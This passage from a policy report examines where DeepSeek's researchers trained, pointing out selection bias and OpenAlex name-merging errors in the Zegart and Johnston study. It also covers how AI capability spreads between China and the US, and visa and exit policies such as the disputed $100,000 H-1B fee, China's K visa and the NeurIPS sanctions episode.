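In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model performed about as well on reasoning tasks as one of OpenAI's best. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines where the people behind DeepSeek's models trained. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex to look up the researchers named on the company's first five papers, then reconstructed each person's career from the addresses on their publications. In June 2026, they published an update through the Hoover Institution that added the papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4.

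| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known employers | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| At US institutions for five years or more | 9 | 13 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train researchers at the frontier of AI without sending them abroad, and that the United States trains others who then take their skills to China. In the update, 70.3% of the authors who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China, and a longer stay in the United States did not make people more likely to remain there. That last result is weak because only 13 people had stayed five years or more.

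The first conclusion, that most DeepSeek researchers never left China, depends partly on the authors with no known employer. In 2025 there were 22 of them. The share of authors who had only been at Chinese institutions would be 60% if none of the 22 had ever left China, and 50% if all of them had. In 2026 there were 85, and the same calculation gives a range of 41% to 65%. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the update supports the conclusion less strongly than the first study did.

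Researchers who have only ever been at Chinese institutions may still have been influenced from abroad. A student who never left Beijing may have had a supervisor with an American doctorate, or may have trained at Microsoft's laboratory there. In the chemistry study, most of the benefit came through people who had not moved. DeepSeek's authors could reflect a later stage of the same process, so the fact that most of them trained in China is not evidence that earlier migration was unimportant.

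### Why a company's staff can't measure US retention

Two studies of whether Chinese AI researchers stay in the United States seem to conflict because they selected researchers differently. Sheehan and Zhuang began with Chinese researchers in the United States, looked up where they went, and found that 87 of 100 had stayed at US institutions. Zegart and Johnston began with people who had written papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found that most of those trained in the United States had returned to China.

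Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, 900 stay and 100 go home. A company in Hangzhou then hires 20 of the 100. An analyst who looked only at that company would calculate a return rate of 100% instead of the true 10%, because all of its US-trained employees are returnees. A study of OpenAI's staff would be biased the other way, because it would leave out nearly everyone who had returned to China.

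The DeepSeek studies can therefore show that some people with American experience helped build the company's models, but not that the United States is bad at keeping researchers. Zegart and Johnston write that those who train in the United States "are not retained", but their data support this only for people who later worked with DeepSeek, who almost by definition had not been retained.

OpenAlex placed 15 people in the sample at American institutions in 2025, although all of them had recently co-written papers with DeepSeek. Some may have left the company or contributed from outside it. Others may have profiles that include papers by someone else with the same name.

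### Checking the careers

Zegart and Johnston get at least one career wrong, that of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. They list him among the researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, and suggest that his record reflects lasting collaboration across the two countries. But TechCentral states that he has never studied or worked outside mainland China. Fortune (2025) reports that he enrolled at Zhejiang University at 17 and completed a master's degree in 2010. He then moved to Chengdu to write share-trading software, and in 2015 he co-founded the investment firm High-Flyer, according to VnExpress' *From gifted student to billionaire CEO*.

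OpenAlex had probably mixed his papers with those of another Wenfeng Liang. Such errors can make researchers appear to have moved between China and the United States when they did not. The DeepSeek Liang is one of the company's few authors whose life is well documented, and most of the others have no published biography that would expose a similar mistake.

Some of the American institutions listed as employers of DeepSeek's authors are also implausible. They include ORCID and Creative Commons, which writes the licenses under which many papers appear. Software probably mistook an ORCID link and a license notice for addresses.

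Other entries are odd but could be correct. OpenAlex linked DeepSeek authors to Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer center in Houston and several drug companies. It also listed an author called Minghua Zhang at Stony Brook University and the State University of New York for more than a decade. Some AI researchers work in medicine, and a long academic career in New York doesn't rule out later work with DeepSeek. Settling these cases would require a CV or a reply from the author.

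Four authors appeared never to have studied or worked in China. Since they had written papers for a Chinese company, either they worked from abroad or their profiles were incomplete or belonged to someone else.

Correcting Liang's record would reduce the number of authors with American ties from 49 to 48 and could raise the number who never left China from 111 to 112. That change is small, but more corrections could make it larger. According to OpenAlex, 31 of the 49 had spent only one year in the United States, and a single paper with an American address could produce such a record. The two-paper rule that Siraj and colleagues used for Indian scientists would have removed many such stays, but Zegart and Johnston don't mention using a rule like it.

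If all 31 short stays were false, only 18 of the 201 authors would have American ties, and as many as 142 (71%) would never have left China. False moves therefore make China's own training look less important than it is, while split profiles, which hide real moves, make it look more important. Only checking the authors one by one would show which error is more common.

Merging namesakes' records could also account for some of the citation advantage that Zegart and Johnston found among authors with American experience. Authors with American ties had a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for all authors. When a database adds a California namesake's papers to an author's profile, it creates a false American tie and raises the author's citation count.

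The same problem weakens their claim that DeepSeek's team was more experienced than people thought. Its median h-index was 7, compared with 6 for the people behind OpenAI's o1 model. Because Chinese names in pinyin are especially easy to confuse, merged records probably inflate DeepSeek's figure more than OpenAI's. The rise in median citations between the two studies is also weak evidence of earlier experience, because much of it may have come from other researchers citing DeepSeek's own papers.

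### How AI capability spreads without people

Chinese and American companies can learn from each other without hiring each other's staff. What a company gains from a rival depends on the method it uses.

| Route | What a rival can get | What it usually still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Methods and results | Failed attempts and practical details |
| Downloadable models | A working model to study and adapt | The data and process used to train it |
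| Answers from a rival's model | Examples for training its own model | The rival's methods and equipment |
| Theft of files | Designs, code or trade secrets | The experience needed to use them well |
| Hiring a researcher | Experience, judgment and contacts | Computing power and the former employer's files |

DeepSeek's papers are an example of AI capability spreading through publication. In May 2024, the company described a model design that cut its training costs by 42.5% compared with an earlier model. Any company in California could read the paper and try the design the same week.

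Downloadable (open-weight) models were especially important when Chinese companies began to compete with ChatGPT. Many of their laboratories initially built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. DeepSeek has also released its models as open weights, including V4 in April 2026.

In distillation, a company sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be legitimate. For example, DeepSeek used its R1 model to improve six smaller models based on Llama and on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

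The White House's science and technology office has accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese ones, of large-scale efforts of this kind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a joint report that November and concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committee also argued for penalties on companies that extract capabilities illicitly, so the report is both an assessment and part of a political case.

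If the committee is right that distillation is a major source of China's progress, stopping researchers from moving would do little about it. But distillation also requires skilled people, because a company that has collected a million good answers from another model still has to know how to train a large model on them. Distillation may therefore make good engineers more valuable.

Theft is harder to assess because thieves try not to leave evidence. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology. Linwei Ding's case involved both files and a person, since he copied files at Google and planned to use them at his own company in China.

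Computing power limits what researchers can do with their knowledge. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. A returnee who knew exactly how to repeat the training but had only 100 of those chips would need more than three years, not counting earlier experiments. DeepSeek's claimed cost of about $6 million covers only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that the company's computing actually cost closer to half a billion dollars.

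The United States still has much better access to advanced chips, which Sheehan and Zhuang count among its main advantages. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that government policy and constraints on China's industry have led its developers to pursue other kinds of progress. A shortage of chips can also make some people more valuable, such as engineers who know how to train a model with half the usual computing power.

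### How much movement matters now

One reason to think that researchers' movement still matters greatly is that the leading American companies publish so little. Rivals can learn a published method for free, but they have to rediscover a secret one, steal it or hire someone who knows it. As companies become more secretive, each experienced employee becomes more valuable to competitors. The chemistry study shows that a few dozen people can affect whole fields for decades, and Yang's career shows that one returnee can start a major AI company.

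Experience abroad may now matter less to Chinese AI. DeepSeek's founder built one of China's best-known AI companies without having studied or worked abroad. At least two fifths of the authors in the 2026 study had also never left China, according to their career records. Chinese engineers can now gain experience with large models at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, whereas in 2010 the best place in Beijing to learn how a leading company did AI research may well have been Microsoft's laboratory. A recruit from California also brings less new knowledge when Chinese companies can download strong models and study the answers of those they can't download.

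These arguments are mostly about different people. A typical graduate with one NeurIPS paper probably takes little to China that a company there could not find elsewhere. An engineer who has spent three years training unreleased models at a leading American company may take a great deal. The NeurIPS counts weight both equally, or omit the engineer if they have not published. A government worried about losing capability should therefore pay more attention to the few people with unusual experience than to the total number who leave.

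How much a Chinese company gains by hiring someone from an American AI company depends on how far the American company's secret methods are ahead of what Chinese companies have worked out. If the gap is a few months, the hire saves a few months. If it is several years in some area, such as running very large groups of chips reliably, one small team could make a large difference. An economist could test this by comparing how quickly Chinese companies reproduce an unpublished method with and without hiring someone who worked on it. The DeepSeek studies can't provide that comparison because they record where people worked, not what they learned there.

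## Work visas, recruiting offers and limits on leaving, from 2020

Governments can compete for AI researchers by making it easier to enter the country or harder to leave. Since 2020, Britain, China and several other countries have opened visas that don't require a job offer, while the United States has tried to charge employers $100,000 for many new work visas. China has also reportedly stopped some AI specialists from going abroad.

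### What other countries offer

Britain opened its Global Talent visa in February 2020. It has no minimum salary and no limit on how many people can receive it. Most applicants need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Researchers with a suitable academic post or fellowship can get an endorsement quickly, while others submit their work for peer review. The visa lasts up to five years, and researchers can usually apply to settle permanently after three.

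In 2025, the visa cost £766, plus £1,035 a year for access to the health service, or about £5,900 for one adult staying five years. Britain grants a few thousand of these visas a year to main applicants in science, technology and the arts, only some of whom are AI researchers. In 2025 the government also set up a £54 million fund to bring 60 to 80 researchers to Britain, including members of their teams. That is £675,000 to £900,000 per person, including research costs.

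China's K visa, which began in October 2025, is for young foreigners in science and technology. Under the published rules, holders need no Chinese employer or invitation, and permitted activities include research exchanges, entrepreneurship and business. It is unclear from the rules whether holders can take an ordinary job. China's main science foundation also funds foreign scientists at several career stages.

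Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Trump administration that the K visa was a "powerful magnet" for talent while the United States was discouraging applicants, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The evidence so far doesn't support this. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that China was still struggling to recruit foreign AI researchers. But the report's 30-to-1 ratio can't measure the visa's effect, because it comes from a conference whose authors submitted their papers months before the visa existed.

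| Place | What it offers | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €500 million for 2025 to 2027, including extra money for researchers who relocate | Winners of competitive research grants |
| Canada | C$1.7 billion over 12 years, to recruit more than 1,000 researchers | Mainly researchers whom universities put forward |
| South Korea | Long-term residence through a "Top-Tier" visa | People in advanced industries with a graduate degree from a top-100 university, experience at a leading company and a high salary |
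| Singapore | A five-year pass that isn't tied to one employer | People who earn at least S$30,000 a month or have outstanding achievements |
| United Arab Emirates | A ten-year "golden visa" | Among others, scientists with a strong record and an official recommendation |

Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, also founded a university devoted to AI in 2019 and gave its students full scholarships.

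Most of these figures are budgets or targets, which don't show how many people came. The clearest sign of demand was in Canada, which in July 2023 offered work permits to up to 10,000 holders of the H-1B, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners. Applications reached the limit within two days. But applying is a much smaller commitment than moving, and most of the applicants were probably not AI researchers.

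### University rank and publications as entry tests

Several of these routes rely on the reputation of an applicant's university instead of assessing the applicant individually. Britain's High Potential Individual visa, which opened in 2022, is for people who graduated from a leading foreign university in the past five years. The government chooses the universities from three international rankings. In November 2025 it extended the list from roughly the top 50 to the top 100 and limited the visa to 8,000 applicants a year.

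Singapore uses a points system for its ordinary professional work pass. An applicant normally needs 40 points. A degree from a top-tier university is worth 20, and other recognized degrees are worth 10. China's K visa requires a degree from or a post at a "well-known" university or research institute, which leaves officials a lot of discretion.

The three university rankings Britain uses depend partly on publication databases. All of them count citations in some form, and one also counts the people on Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers. A graduate can therefore qualify for a visa or be refused one because of papers by professors they never met. The test is quick and hard to fake, but it excludes excellent researchers from obscure universities while admitting average ones from famous universities.

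### The $100,000 fee on H-1B visas

US companies compete for 65,000 new H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities. Universities and nonprofit research institutes are exempt from this limit. Employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in fees (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). In September 2025, President Trump ordered an additional $100,000 payment, mainly for workers coming from abroad.

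| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 21, 2025 | The fee took effect |
| December 23, 2025 | Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld it |
| June 8, 2026 | Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston struck it down in a case brought by 20 states |
| June 12, 2026 | The government could charge it again while an appeals court considered whether to suspend Sorokin's ruling |
| July 24, 2026 | The appeals court refused, so the government had to stop charging it |
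| August 2026 | The government proposed a new fee of $103,265 through the normal rulemaking process |
| September 18, 2026 | The White House announced that Trump had extended the original order for a year |

Judge Howell treated the fee as a condition on entering the country, which Congress has given presidents broad power to restrict, while Judge Sorokin treated it as a tax, which only Congress can authorize. A California judge also threw out the policies implementing the fee because the agencies had not followed rulemaking procedures, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

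Trump's extension did not lift the ban on collecting the fee. Pavithran reports in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* that when Trump announced the extension, the government was still appealing Sorokin's ruling and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was challenging Howell's.

The proposed fee would affect different AI researchers from the original. The original fee allowed exceptions for hires in the "national interest", but officials said these exceptions would be "extraordinarily rare". It also generally exempted foreigners already in the United States on student visas. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026), the proposed fee would cover them but exempt universities.

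| Hire | Original fee | Proposed fee |
|---|---|---|
| A company hires a researcher who lives in Toronto | Yes | Yes |
| A company hires a new graduate on a US student visa | Usually no | Yes |
| A US university hires a researcher who lives in Toronto | Yes | No |
| An employer renews a worker's H-1B | Usually no | No |

The proposed fee would probably matter more for AI, because so many foreign researchers at US companies first came as students. A large company can easily afford $100,000 for someone it pays a million dollars a year, but a start-up might not be able to. For a university bringing in a junior researcher paid $70,000 a year, the original fee would have been more than the researcher's annual salary.

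Employers had made only 85 payments of the original fee, totaling $8.5 million, by February 15, 2026, according to Fox News' *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100K H-1B visa fee* (2026). Those payments cover an unusually quiet period, because companies had used up that year's visas before the fee began and couldn't apply for the next year's until April. The low count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the fee deterred nearly all employers.

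The government expects the proposed fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year. At $103,265 each, that is about 85,200 payments, almost exactly the number of visas available each year. The estimate therefore assumes employers would still want every visa at the higher price. Barnes & Thornburg also describes press reports of a possible $100,000 fee on the program that lets foreign graduates work in the United States for up to three years after their studies. If the government adopted both fees, an employer might have to pay twice to hire and keep the same graduate.

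Another change may help well-paid AI researchers. The government holds a lottery when companies apply for more H-1B visas than are available, and a December 2025 rule favors people with higher salaries, according to Akin Gump's *Major H-1B Visa Changes* (2025). Someone at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries, and someone at the lowest gets one. The government estimated that the chance of selection would rise from about 30% to 61% at the highest level and fall to 15% at the lowest. The levels are based on pay in the same occupation and area, so a young researcher can still have a low chance if colleagues nearby earn more.

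In January 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told public universities and state agencies that they needed written permission from the state's workforce commission to sponsor an H-1B worker. An AI department at a public university in Texas may therefore struggle to hire from abroad even if it doesn't have to pay a federal fee.

### Visas for extraordinary ability

The H-1B fee doesn't apply to the O-1A visa, which is for people with "extraordinary ability" in fields such as science and business. The O-1A has no annual limit, but an employer or agent must apply for the researcher. The researcher needs either a major international award or evidence that meets at least three of eight criteria, which include writing scholarly articles, judging other people's work, making original contributions of major significance and earning a high salary. Officials then consider whether the evidence as a whole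 shows that the person is near the top of the field.

Publications can help with several of these criteria. Official guidance lists papers in highly ranked journals, high citation rates and a high h-index as useful evidence. The invented researcher with six papers could point to her NeurIPS papers and probably a high salary. If she had also reviewed papers for a conference, she could argue that she met three criteria. Her h-index of 5 would not be impressive, so her lawyer would probably emphasize the 220 citations to her 2020 paper.

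The EB-1A green card has similar requirements, and researchers can apply for it themselves. But the US limits the number of green cards for people born in any one country, so a researcher born in China may wait much longer than an equally accomplished one born in Malaysia.

These routes suit people whose work is public. An engineer who has spent years on secret systems can use evidence of salary or an important role, but has to rely much more on letters from employers and colleagues. A government that wanted to attract people with the most valuable tacit knowledge would therefore need to consider evidence other than papers and citations.

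### What companies do without the visas

A company that can't hire someone in the United States may hire abroad instead. The economist Britta Glennon tested this in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024). The annual H-1B limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Glennon used government data on the foreign operations of American multinationals to compare those that had relied heavily on the visas with those that had not. She also used later visa lotteries, in which chance determined which companies got the workers they wanted.

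Companies created about 0.4 jobs abroad for each H-1B worker they could not hire, and about 0.9 at the most globalized companies. The growth was strongest in Canada, India and China. If large companies lost 1,000 visas, they would add about 400 jobs abroad. The other 600 jobs might go to Americans or stay unfilled.

The estimate may be too low for AI research, since companies such as Google and Microsoft already have laboratories in several countries. Pavithran reports that Google's parent company Alphabet and other heavy users of H-1B visas have taken steps to expand in India. A researcher at a laboratory in India still works for an American company, but the people they train and the companies they later start are more likely to be in India.

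*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022), by Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen, gives some support to critics of H-1B visas. It compares companies that won the visa lotteries for 2006 and 2007 with companies that lost. Winning an extra visa had little or no measurable effect on patents, and the new worker mostly replaced someone the company would otherwise have employed.

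Glennon studied multinationals, which can easily move work abroad, while the lotteries in the other study involved many smaller companies that could not. Neither study examined AI researchers, who are a small and unusual group among H-1B workers.

### How China limits departures

Some of China's limits on leaving are in published laws. Its 2012 exit and entry law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if government departments decide that the person might endanger national security or interests. A law on state secrets, revised in 2024, requires people with access to classified material to get approval before going abroad, and some restrictions continue for a time after they leave the job. These laws could cover an AI researcher on a military project, but neither forbids AI researchers in general from traveling.

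The evidence of wider limits comes from the press. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them as a bargaining chip. In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many researchers are affected.

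The best-known case involves Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user). Manus moved its base to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would review whether the deal followed Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In March, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. In April, China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

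The review and the prohibition were official decisions, but the ban on the founders' travel was known only from press reports. If those reports were accurate, the Chinese government can still stop founders from leaving China when they return, even after they have moved their company's headquarters to Singapore.

New Chinese entry and exit rules also appeared in 2026. The Straits Times links them to China's wider effort to open up to international researchers. That effort may conflict with the reported limits on Chinese specialists. The limits may keep some people in China, but they may also discourage researchers abroad from going back, since they might reasonably worry about whether they could leave again.

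Limits on leaving make retention figures harder to interpret. A researcher who stays in Beijing because the work is good counts the same as one whose employer has taken their passport. But the press reports of these limits mostly concern founders and staff at leading companies, so the limits probably explain little of the rise in China's retention rate among thousands of NeurIPS authors.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

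Researchers can also lose access to a foreign conference even if they aren't trying to move abroad. In March 2026, NeurIPS told authors that, as an American organization, it could not provide services such as peer review to institutions under US sanctions. It linked to a government search tool that covered many more organizations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude. Researchers at Huawei and other Chinese companies might have been unable to submit papers.

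Chinese scientific bodies reacted quickly. The China Computer Federation called on its members to boycott the conference. The China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would not count papers from the 2026 conference when assessing researchers.

NeurIPS reversed the policy within days and apologized, blaming poor communication with its lawyers. It limited the exclusion to those on a much narrower list, which the US Treasury uses to block dealings with people and groups such as terrorists and criminals. A Chinese company that faces only export controls, such as Zhipu, is not automatically on that list.

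A boycott of NeurIPS could have distorted the most widely used count of AI researchers, which is based on the conference's authors. In 2025, about 41% of NeurIPS authors worked in China and 34% in the United States. If a quarter of the authors in China had stayed away, China's share would have fallen to 34% and the US share would have risen to 38%, returning the United States to the lead even though no researcher had changed jobs.

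### How many scientists are leaving for China

News stories about famous scientists moving to China can mislead readers about how many are leaving. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* said that "dozens" had gone that year. The newspaper chose ten whose stories had "resonated" with its readers, including a black-hole physicist, a neurobiologist and Omar Yaghi, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who joined Tsinghua to lead a research center that uses AI.

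Only a few of these scientists work mainly on AI. The clearest examples are Ling Haibin, who helped create the first plant-identification app and moved from New York to Westlake University in Hangzhou, and Liang Jie, a computer-vision scientist. The United States has about 14,000 active AI researchers, according to Digital Science figures summarized by Ifeng. Even if 50 scientists had left and all had been AI researchers in the United States, they would have made up less than 0.4% of that total.

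Ordinary turnover would probably produce more departures than the newspaper mentions. About 42% of NeurIPS authors in the United States in 2025 had a first degree from China. The same share of the 14,000 would be nearly 5,900 people. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers for six years, and ten of them moved to China, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate, about 100 of the 5,900 would leave for China every year.

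This is a rough estimate, because all 100 had published at NeurIPS and the wider group may behave differently. But it shows why you can't tell from a list of ten names whether departures are rising, since a newspaper could publish such a list every year while the rate stayed the same. The study by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues implies that about 1,750 scientists of Chinese descent in all fields left the United States for China in 2021, far more than "dozens".

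The list is better evidence of why people move, and a visa would not address some of their reasons. According to the South China Morning Post, some scientists left because they had too little research money or thought Western institutions rarely put Chinese academics in charge of projects.

### Easier entry or tighter control

In *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?*, the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF proposes easing entry for foreign AI researchers with at least a master's degree, through either a special H-1B category or a green-card route. It also recommends five-year grants for leading university researchers, so that more of them stay to teach.

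ITIF relies mainly on MacroPolo's figures for the top 20% and top 2% of AI researchers. Of the top 20% working at US institutions in 2022, 38% came from China and 37% from the United States. Among the top 2%, the share who started out in the United States fell from 35% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while China's share rose from 10% to 26%. The share of the top 2% working in the United States fell from 65% to 57%. These figures suggest that the United States can rely less on its own graduates than before, but they don't show that visas caused the decline. China was also training many more people and creating more jobs for them.

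Some of ITIF's other evidence is weaker. It cites the consulting firm Bain's forecast of 1.3 million AI jobs by 2027 and only 645,000 people to fill them. The forecast covers a much broader workforce than researchers, so it provides little evidence about whether researchers need a special visa. ITIF also argues that each Chinese-born AI researcher who goes to the United States leaves China with one fewer, but it overlooks what China can gain from researchers who later return or keep working with colleagues there.

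Damien Ma, who leads the NeurIPS count at Carnegie China, wants the United States to revoke the 2020 proclamation that keeps out some Chinese graduate students. He argues that American progress at the frontier of AI depends heavily on people from China. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 87 of the 100 Chinese researchers stayed at US institutions, which supports his case because it suggests that the United States keeps most of the benefit of admitting such people.

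The main argument for tighter control of H-1B visas is that employers have used them to replace Americans with cheaper workers. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), the order that created the fee, makes this argument. It cites 6.1% unemployment among recent computer-science graduates and a software company that won approval for more than 5,000 H-1B workers around the time it announced over 15,000 layoffs. In *Court Rejects Chamber of Commerce's Bid to Bar $100K H-1B Entry Bar*, the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, defended Howell's decision to uphold the fee.

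Doran, Gelber and Isen's lottery study found that H-1B workers often displaced others at the same company, which gives this argument some support. But the argument fits routine programming jobs much better than AI research. A company that pays a foreign researcher a million dollars a year isn't trying to save on wages. A high salary threshold would address underpayment more directly than a fee, because a company could partly recover the fee by paying the worker less.

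Supporters of tighter control also have a security argument, and Linwei Ding's theft from Google is a good reason to take it seriously. But charging a fee does not vet the person admitted. ITIF accepts that theft is a legitimate concern and recommends better laboratory security instead of keeping researchers out. Better security would have been more useful against Ding, who already worked at Google when he copied its files.

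The proposals from ITIF and Ma would help different people. A special visa for AI researchers would mostly benefit those who already have a graduate degree and an employer. Ending the 2020 proclamation would help students who have published little and would probably fail any test based on citations. If one in 20 of the 3,000 to 5,000 students in CSET's annual estimate would have gone into AI, the United States would be turning away 150 to 250 future AI researchers a year, more than the 100 or so who probably leave for China.
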